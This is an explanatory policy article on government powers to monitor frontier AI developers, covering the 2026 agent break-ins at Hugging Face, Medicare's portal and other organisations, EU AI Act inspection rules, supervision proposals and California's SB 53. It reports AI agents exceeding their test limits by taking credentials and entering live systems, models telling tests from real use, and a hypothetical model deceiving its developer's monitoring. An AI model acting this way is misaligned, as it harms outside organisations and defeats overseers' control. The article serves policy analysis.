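# Government rights to monitor AI development and the accountability of developers

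## What monitoring and accountability mean, and what happened in 2026

Government monitoring of AI development means public authorities observing how companies build, test and use their most capable AI models. Developer accountability covers how those companies have to answer for harm their models cause. Both became pressing political questions in 2026, after AI agents from the American companies OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) got into other organisations' computer systems during research and testing. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps.

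Calls for government monitoring of AI development predate the incidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that regulators would need "visibility" into development. It suggested disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection, backed by a supervisory authority or a licensing system, but also warned about overregulation. The difficulty remains, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

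A monitoring power is legal authority to obtain information about a developer's models and practices. Governments have learned much of what they know about AI companies without such a power, because the companies volunteered the information.

### How a frontier model comes into use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it is the developer (the "provider" in EU law). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model, often inside its own product.

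Training starts from a very large body of text and other data. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer then refines the model to follow instructions, handle particular kinds of work and refuse dangerous requests. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from this later stage, known as post-training, which includes letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

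Testing overlaps with all of this. A developer will often switch off safeguards that customers would encounter, to learn the full range of what a model can do, including the most harmful things. Some tests run on systems that outside contractors build. Up to this point, the developer is usually the only company that has the model.

Internal deployment comes next, or at the same time. The company uses the model for its own research or coding, and may do so months before release or with no plan to release it. The developer is then also the deployer, and there are no customers to notice if something goes wrong.

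A developer can release a model in several ways. If it offers the model as a chatbot, it is both the developer and the deployer. It can also sell access through an interface that other companies' software can call. If a bank uses that interface to build a customer assistant, the bank is the deployer and the AI company is still the developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can no longer see or stop most uses.

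### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers before anyone knows what the next one can do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed the amount of computing power used in training as a first marker. A developer can estimate that amount in advance, unlike a model's dangerous capabilities.

Training compute is measured in operations, each a single elementary calculation such as one multiplication. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2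 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and well below California's.

Both thresholds are crude. Anderljung and colleagues themselves noted that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, and neither threshold includes the computing power a finished model uses to answer its users.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with safeguards reduced, and they sought the test's solutions in Hugging Face's live production database. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the compromise lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity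 on its own side on 19 July. The agents also got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's first notice mentioned a "pre-release" model. A week later, the company explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, named an internal-only research model as the main driver of the episode.

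After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, with the first incident occurring in April. In the worst case, the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third, a model compromised a company's web application. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

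Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. The misunderstanding left machines connected to the internet when both firms thought they were sealed off. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match its makers' intentions. This is the company's assessment of itself, and its own account includes evidence against it. In all four runs of the worst case, the model recognised at some point that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

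The Australian case was the last to become public. On 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the access controls of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September, two weeks after OpenAI had emailed the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had read public and non-public files, which OpenAI described as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

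By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. *Scoop*, an Axios report by Mills (2026), put the number of security incidents under investigation at the leading companies in the tens of thousands. Far fewer of these may be actual break-ins, since Anthropic's 481 million transcripts yielded four confirmed break-ins.

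### The rungs of monitoring

What a government could have learned about these events depends on the kind of access it had. Forms of monitoring can be ordered roughly from weak to strong, and a company can grant any of them voluntarily or under legal compulsion. The order is only rough because different forms reveal different things. For example, a subpoena can obtain emails that no outside tester of a model would see.

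At the lowest level of monitoring, a developer notifies an authority that it has trained, or is about to train, a model above the threshold. Such a notice would have put OpenAI's internal research model on an official list while the public was unaware of it, but officials would not have learned how the model behaved.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks, and system cards, which report a model's test results at release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The system card for Mythos 5, one of the three Claude models involved, lists the hacking benchmarks Anthropic used. Readers could not have learned from it that some test machines had a live internet connection, because Anthropic did not know this either.

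On the third rung, officials ask questions that the company has to answer. One tool is the request for information, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, asking whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Officials can use these demands to learn what a company knows but has not published, such as the names of affected organisations, but not what the company has failed to find. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in August how many outside organisations its models had broken into, the company could have reported only the three it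 knew about.

Outside testing reduces that dependence because the tester runs the model and sees the results first-hand. When a government or an independent body tests a model before release, this is called pre-deployment review. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face breach. But a tester who sees only models intended for release would not have seen the research prototype. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing may miss dangerous capabilities.

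An examiner with access to weights and internal systems can also run the model without its safeguards, retrain it to see what it is capable of, and read the logs of what agents have done. OpenAI's logs held early evidence of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the intrusion. But an examiner sees only what the terms of access cover. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents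 hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the Medicare breach, which had happened less than three weeks before it began.

The most intensive form of monitoring is continuous presence. In October an Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If the people on site are officials with the power to gather information and discretion over what to do with it, the arrangement amounts to supervision, as in banking. An expert at OpenAI could have known of the Medicare breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) established from documents tabled in parliament that the company's security team had recorded the breach by then, four weeks before the email to Australia.

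That expert would still have missed much. OpenAI's review covers around 50 petabytes of data and uses about 7,000 specialised processors. Nobody can read that much data, so a monitor on site would rely on the company's own search tools, and a tool of this kind missed Anthropic's fourth case.

### Four kinds of accountability

Regulators can penalize a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone can prove a loss. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, on the theory that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. On 4 December, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent its requests and was assessing the replies. The Act has exemptions for research, but it is unsettled whether they cover a test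 that goes wrong inside a laboratory.

Civil damages go to whoever suffered the harm. A claimant normally has to show that it suffered a loss and that the defendant caused it. Negligence also requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not. Damages are meant for claimants like the company whose live database Claude entered. They fit the Medicare portal case poorly, because a court would struggle to put a price on some aggregate statistics and a list of file names.

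Criminal liability can bring fines or, for individuals, prison. Prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when no employee ordered an AI agent to break in. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had allegedly entered bank networks, according to *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha. The article adds that California had sued OpenAI two days earlier. Mayes said she was gathering evidence before any decision on charges.

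Companies also answer to legislatures and the public, without facing fines or damages. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. He conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

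### Why monitoring and accountability depend on each other

A court or regulator can judge only what it can find out. Hugging Face was unusual in detecting its intruders itself. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. An organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot sue over it, and no prosecutor will open a case. The two companies themselves published much of what the Commission and the American attorneys general are now asking about.

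Monitoring also needs accountability, because a developer that risks nothing by answering late or in part has little reason to do better. Kwon explained OpenAI's weeks of silence towards Australia by saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. At the time, the Australian government was still only considering whether to make reporting of AI incidents mandatory.

Monitoring and accountability can also work against each other. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records, and their findings have become the starting point for investigations of them. If companies are penalized for what they report, and nobody outside can check what they leave out, they can reduce their penalties by searching less. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, then 481 million transcripts, and published what it found both times. A company that expected a lawsuit over every finding would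 have had good reason not to do the second search.

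## The case for a binding power to inspect developers

Supporters of binding inspection want public officials to be able to inspect frontier AI companies without their consent. Officials could demand documents, question staff and run the models themselves, and a company that refused would face a penalty. The idea dates to at least 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a supervisory authority might need powers to request information, investigate company sites and require audits. The fullest version now in force is the European Union's, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

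### Why supporters want compulsion

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they decide what to publish. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach four weeks before Australia heard of it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that if officials cannot observe development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they know it exists.

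Governments could try to get the same access by agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts, which insurers, cloud providers and customers could make a condition of doing business with a developer. But the paper acknowledges that a company facing a stop to years of work could withdraw from a contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in statute. Moving abroad would weaken a national law too, unless the law also covers foreign companies that sell into the country, as the AI Act does.

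Competition is another reason to inspect developers. Suppose two developers each have a model that is nearly ready. If one tests for another month, it loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whom the model might have harmed. Both companies might prefer to test for longer if the other did too, but neither wants to wait alone. A rule that binds both removes the disadvantage, provided someone checks that both obey it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that developers can currently revise their own safety commitments at will. Competition gives companies an incentive to cut corners, but we can't infer from this how often they do, and a company that fears for its reputation also has an incentive to be careful.

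Some harms also can't be undone or compensated. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, but that the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once copies of a dangerous model have spread, a court order can't recover them. Other parties also can't currently verify a company's claim that it has deleted a model, because training leaves many copies and intermediate versions on different machines.

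Finally, governments need to see development to know when to act. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, because researchers don't know what abilities a model will have before it is trained, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous further development by itself. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early. The minimum would be mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors permanently based at the companies are a further option. *Radical Optionality* also lists information-gathering powers among the steps governments can take soon without creating large barriers to innovation.

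This argument from uncertainty is stronger for cheap measures than for expensive ones. A government that doesn't know whether a danger is near has good reason to spend a little to find out, but that uncertainty alone doesn't justify the cost of a large team of inspectors.

### Supervision as information plus discretion

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that such a power should take the form of supervision, which combines information-gathering powers with discretion. He models it on banking. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before launch, without first having to suspect wrongdoing. If something worries them, they can give informal advice, require a change or move to formal enforcement.

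The two powers are much less useful apart. Officials who had information but no discretion would have to wait until a company broke a written rule before they could act, while discretion alone would leave them dependent on what the company chose to tell them. Wills adds that combining the powers rewards cooperation, because a company that is open with its supervisors can expect lighter oversight.

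The Hugging Face intrusion shows how supervision differs from ordinary law enforcement. The behaviour behind it had started more than two months earlier, inside OpenAI's systems. A prosecutor would have had no crime to investigate at that point, but a supervisor could have asked how the company contained its agents and told it to fix the problem. This would have worked only if the supervisor had looked in the right place, since OpenAI itself missed several of the signs.

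On this view, regulators should have discretion over AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that lawmakers begin with general duties, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and that regulators closely oversee how developers meet them. "Acceptable" has no fixed meaning, so someone has to judge it case by case. The paper recommends this close oversight only for frontier developers.

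Wills would create the power by banning companies from, for example, training a model above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports, and could then ask for more, observe internal meetings and find out about models that a company uses only internally. At the start they might do little more than spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

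In the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he recommends supervision only when three conditions are met: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Advocates of disclosure rules and of lawsuits dispute the first condition for AI. The record of other industries is relevant mostly to the third.

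### How far the comparison with banks and reactors holds

Wills cites aviation, nuclear power, medicines and environmental protection as fields where governments supervise companies that know more than they do. Banking and nuclear power have the most intensive systems. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, 120 to 160 in all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Both systems are affordable because there are few companies or sites to watch, and frontier AI also has few.

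Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Nuclear inspectors can use an agreed measure of safety, the estimated yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. AI models have no agreed safety measure, so a supervisor would find it harder to hold a company to a standard. Banks also have an unusual relationship with the state. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes supervision as risk management shared by the government and the banks, in which the government can't give up control of the risk that remains. Governments insure deposits and often step in when large banks fail, so they have their own money at stake and can threaten to withhold insurance. AI developers have no such insurance to lose, so a supervisor would need other leverage, such as the power to refuse permission to train a model.

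*Who Can Say No?* argues that frontier AI strains every older form of oversight. Existing systems deal with slower technologies that stay within one country and pose risks that officials could describe in advance and mostly reverse. An AI model may also recognise a check and plan around it. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, whereas a reactor runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

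Supervision has also failed in banking, the industry it comes from. Before the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors examined banks one at a time and neglected the risks that arose between them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. They had discretion over when to act and chose to wait. Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so it is hard to say in advance when waiting is a mistake. An AI supervisor with a vague mandate would have the same difficulty.

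### Belfield's steps and ARI's blueprint

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could build up its control in stages:

- Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is safe, and eventually obtain approval, as for a rocket launch.
- They would report how they protect the training process and the weights from theft, under standards that would become stricter over time.
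- Large data centres would send usage reports to auditors, and inspectors might later visit to check the chips for tampering.
- Regulators would decide whether a high-risk model could be released, based on independent tests.

The third step could be done without revealing much about a company's work. In one scheme, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

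Belfield would enforce all this by controlling access to hardware. A company that refused oversight couldn't accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training requires. He would extend this to countries by creating an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and allowing chip exports only to states with certified rules.

The plan assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling otherwise. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in about two years. At the high estimate, it would take about seven months. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more capable models, and lowering it would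 bring in more companies. Belfield also wrote when a US executive order still required some reporting, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

ARI's blueprint is narrower and closer to draft legislation. It would cover developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its rules would apply to internal use as well as public release. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Its examiners would check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might later take over some of the checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

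A standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would examine company practices, and a separate group would test the models. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examinations can reveal that the company never ran a test it had promised. Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI systems are automating their research, and would report any major change within four business days of discovering it.

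In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI presents this partly as a restraint on power that the government already uses. According to the blueprint, the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases in August 2026, using criteria it had not specified.

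The proposal also addresses a company's fear of incriminating itself. It would not penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect one that corrected errors in its own filings in good faith. But complying would not make a developer immune from lawsuits under state law, so companies would still have some reason not to search thoroughly for victims.

### The EU's powers, step by step

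The EU has already put much of this into law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can start by requesting the records that a developer must keep, plus any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A developer may reply through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

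Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of EU member states. It can do this only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks at EU level. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

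*Article 93* then allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

None of the three articles gives officials a right to enter company offices or sit in on meetings, so the EU system is closer to a strong power of investigation than to the continuous supervision that Wills describes. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It first used those powers publicly in October, with its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

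#### What access means in practice

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the practical detail. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it was not a response to that announcement.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and internal access up to or beyond the level that the company's employees have. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, for instance by altering something inside the model partway through a task to see whether its behaviour changes. The company can't impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

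The Commission may also order a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. If a company could read the evaluators' questions in the logs, it could work out what they suspect and adjust the model or prepare its defence. But logs also help to detect intruders. Without them, the company might have less evidence of what someone did with an evaluator's stolen login details.

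Outside experts have to declare their interests and protect what they learn. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. The developer may object to an appointment, giving reasons, but cannot veto it.

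In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it finds that, at first sight, the developer has broken the law. It could, for example, keep a model off the market, but that would do little about a research model that its developer never meant to sell, such as one of those involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

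#### Fines and the right to reply

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while for any company with a turnover below €500 million the maximum is €15 million. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

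*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, mistakenly gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer information requests or deny access. *Article 101* puts both failures under the same 3% ceiling as other violations. The lower figures match a penalty elsewhere in the Act for giving misleading information to national authorities. If the lower maximum applied, the company in the example could refuse access and risk €200 million, rather than cooperate and risk €600 million for what the evaluators found.

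Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A small number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers. They can't pass the contents on to the developer. The implementing regulation also protects business secrets, but a company can lose that protection if it doesn't justify its claim of secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

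The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a violation ended in July 2026 and the Commission's October requests concerned it, the deadline would move from July 2031 to October 2031, and further steps could extend it as far as July 2036.

### Different designs in South Korea and China

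South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 40, as parliament passed it, the science ministry can demand materials or enter a company's offices to examine its records if it suspects a violation or receives a report of one. It can then order the company to stop the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring that order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Korean officials have the right of entry that the Commission lacks, but the fine would be negligible for a frontier developer.

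China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only for internal research. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data and how people labelled the data. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so they enforce censorship as well as safety.

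### Cost, secrecy and capture

Inspection takes companies time and money, and a cautious official can delay a useful product. Belfield replies that only a few very large companies train frontier models, that they do so once or twice a year, and that they already assess risks internally. His point about company size still holds, but the one about frequency is weaker now that developers gain more of their improvements after the initial training, because officials would have to monitor development continuously. Wills accepts that supervisors could be overzealous and that companies may not know how to comply. He answers that supervisors can begin by learning and giving light guidance, and become stricter only if serious risks appear, whereas a detailed rulebook would burden companies from the start.

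Officials who hold a company's most sensitive information become a target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges, and he regards strong security at the agency as essential. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and not taking away a copy of the weights. Secrecy also prevents the public from seeing what supervisors learn or why they decide not to act. ARI would have the government publish every safety framework and an annual summary of automated research, but keep most of the underlying reports confidential. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because companies will share more if they trust officials to keep the information private.

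Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the hardest objection to answer. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts and describe the industry's influence over American debates about AI regulation as extensive. A supervisor would be especially exposed to capture because its staff would work closely with companies that could later hire them at much higher salaries. Wills believes careful design and good recruitment can contain the risk. ARI proposes rotating examination teams, restricting moves between the government and the companies, and limiting officials' discretion by statute, though those limits would reduce the flexibility Wills values. Under ARI's proposal, the whole system would also expire after nine years unless Congress voted to keep it following a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

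## The case for public disclosure that the state can check

ARI's examiners would have to judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, which assumes that somebody knows what a good one contains. Other researchers and lawmakers think it is too early to make that judgment and want the law to produce evidence first. Under their approach, developers would choose their own methods of managing severe risks, publish them and report what goes wrong. The state would then check whether the published account is true. California passed a law along these lines in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones.

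### Why supporters want evidence before rules

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach, which it calls "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have clarified their liability for harm.

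The approach is meant to ease the evidence dilemma. The report argues that early decisions about a technology are hard to undo, and it uses the history of the internet as an example. If a state had required developers in 2023 to measure hacking ability with a particular set of written questions, companies might still be running that test today, and officials would learn little from it about agents that work through a break-in over many steps.

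Lawmakers who wait for better evidence may not get it, because companies hold much of it. Tobacco manufacturers knew a good deal about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted it, and lawmakers who waited for proof couldn't see the company documents that contained some of it.

The report therefore recommends policies that generate evidence. Developers would publish information about their models under standards that policymakers set, so that readers could compare companies. The law would protect outside evaluators who test a company's claims and employees who report problems. A reporting system would collect cases of actual harm after a model's release. An agency that already regulates medicine or finance might learn from those cases whether its powers cover the problem or the law has a gap. Lawmakers would also need to regularly revise the thresholds that decide which companies a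 law covers, and they might have to replace the measure those thresholds are based on.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, applies this reasoning to California's law. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and should design their own risk management, provided they disclose the evidence behind it and government bodies can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to build up its capacity to test models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

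Several people who contributed to this work have since moved to institutions it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under the law. Two others went to the funder Coefficient Giving. The Carnegie report discloses all of these moves and says that the contributors did the work before changing jobs. The argument should be judged on its merits, but readers have some reason to look closely at the part that leaves safety methods to the companies.

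### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company with less revenue that trains such a model doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

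The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. To qualify, a model must be one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice falls outside the definition, even if the total harm is large.

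The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found some of its provisions thoughtful but objected to the precedent of states, rather than Congress, leading on AI regulation.

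New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California already does. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

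Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance, required from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. An auditor could ask for the record of a test that the developer had promised to run, without waiting for an accident or a tip from an employee.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The shared model makes compliance easier for companies that operate in all three states, but a weakness in it is likely to appear in every state that copies it.

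### One developer's year under SB 53

A hypothetical developer called Alder earned $800 million in 2025. It used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it. SB 53 counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts Alder over the threshold, although the initial training alone would not have done so.

By 1 January 2026, Alder must have a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model has become capable of catastrophic harm and what it does if one has. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight. Alder decides the framework's content. It could treat a model as dangerous only once the model can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided, and no official would have to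 approve that threshold.

At the end of March, Alder sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months unless it has told the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't request them.

Alder releases the model to customers in April. By that day, it must publish a transparency report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The company can black out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

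On 3 June, staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Alder has until 18 June to report this to the Office of Emergency Services. If people had been in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the state can pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but that these reports too are exempt from public records requests.

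If the model had instead broken into another company's database and hurt nobody, Alder might have had nothing to report. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI.

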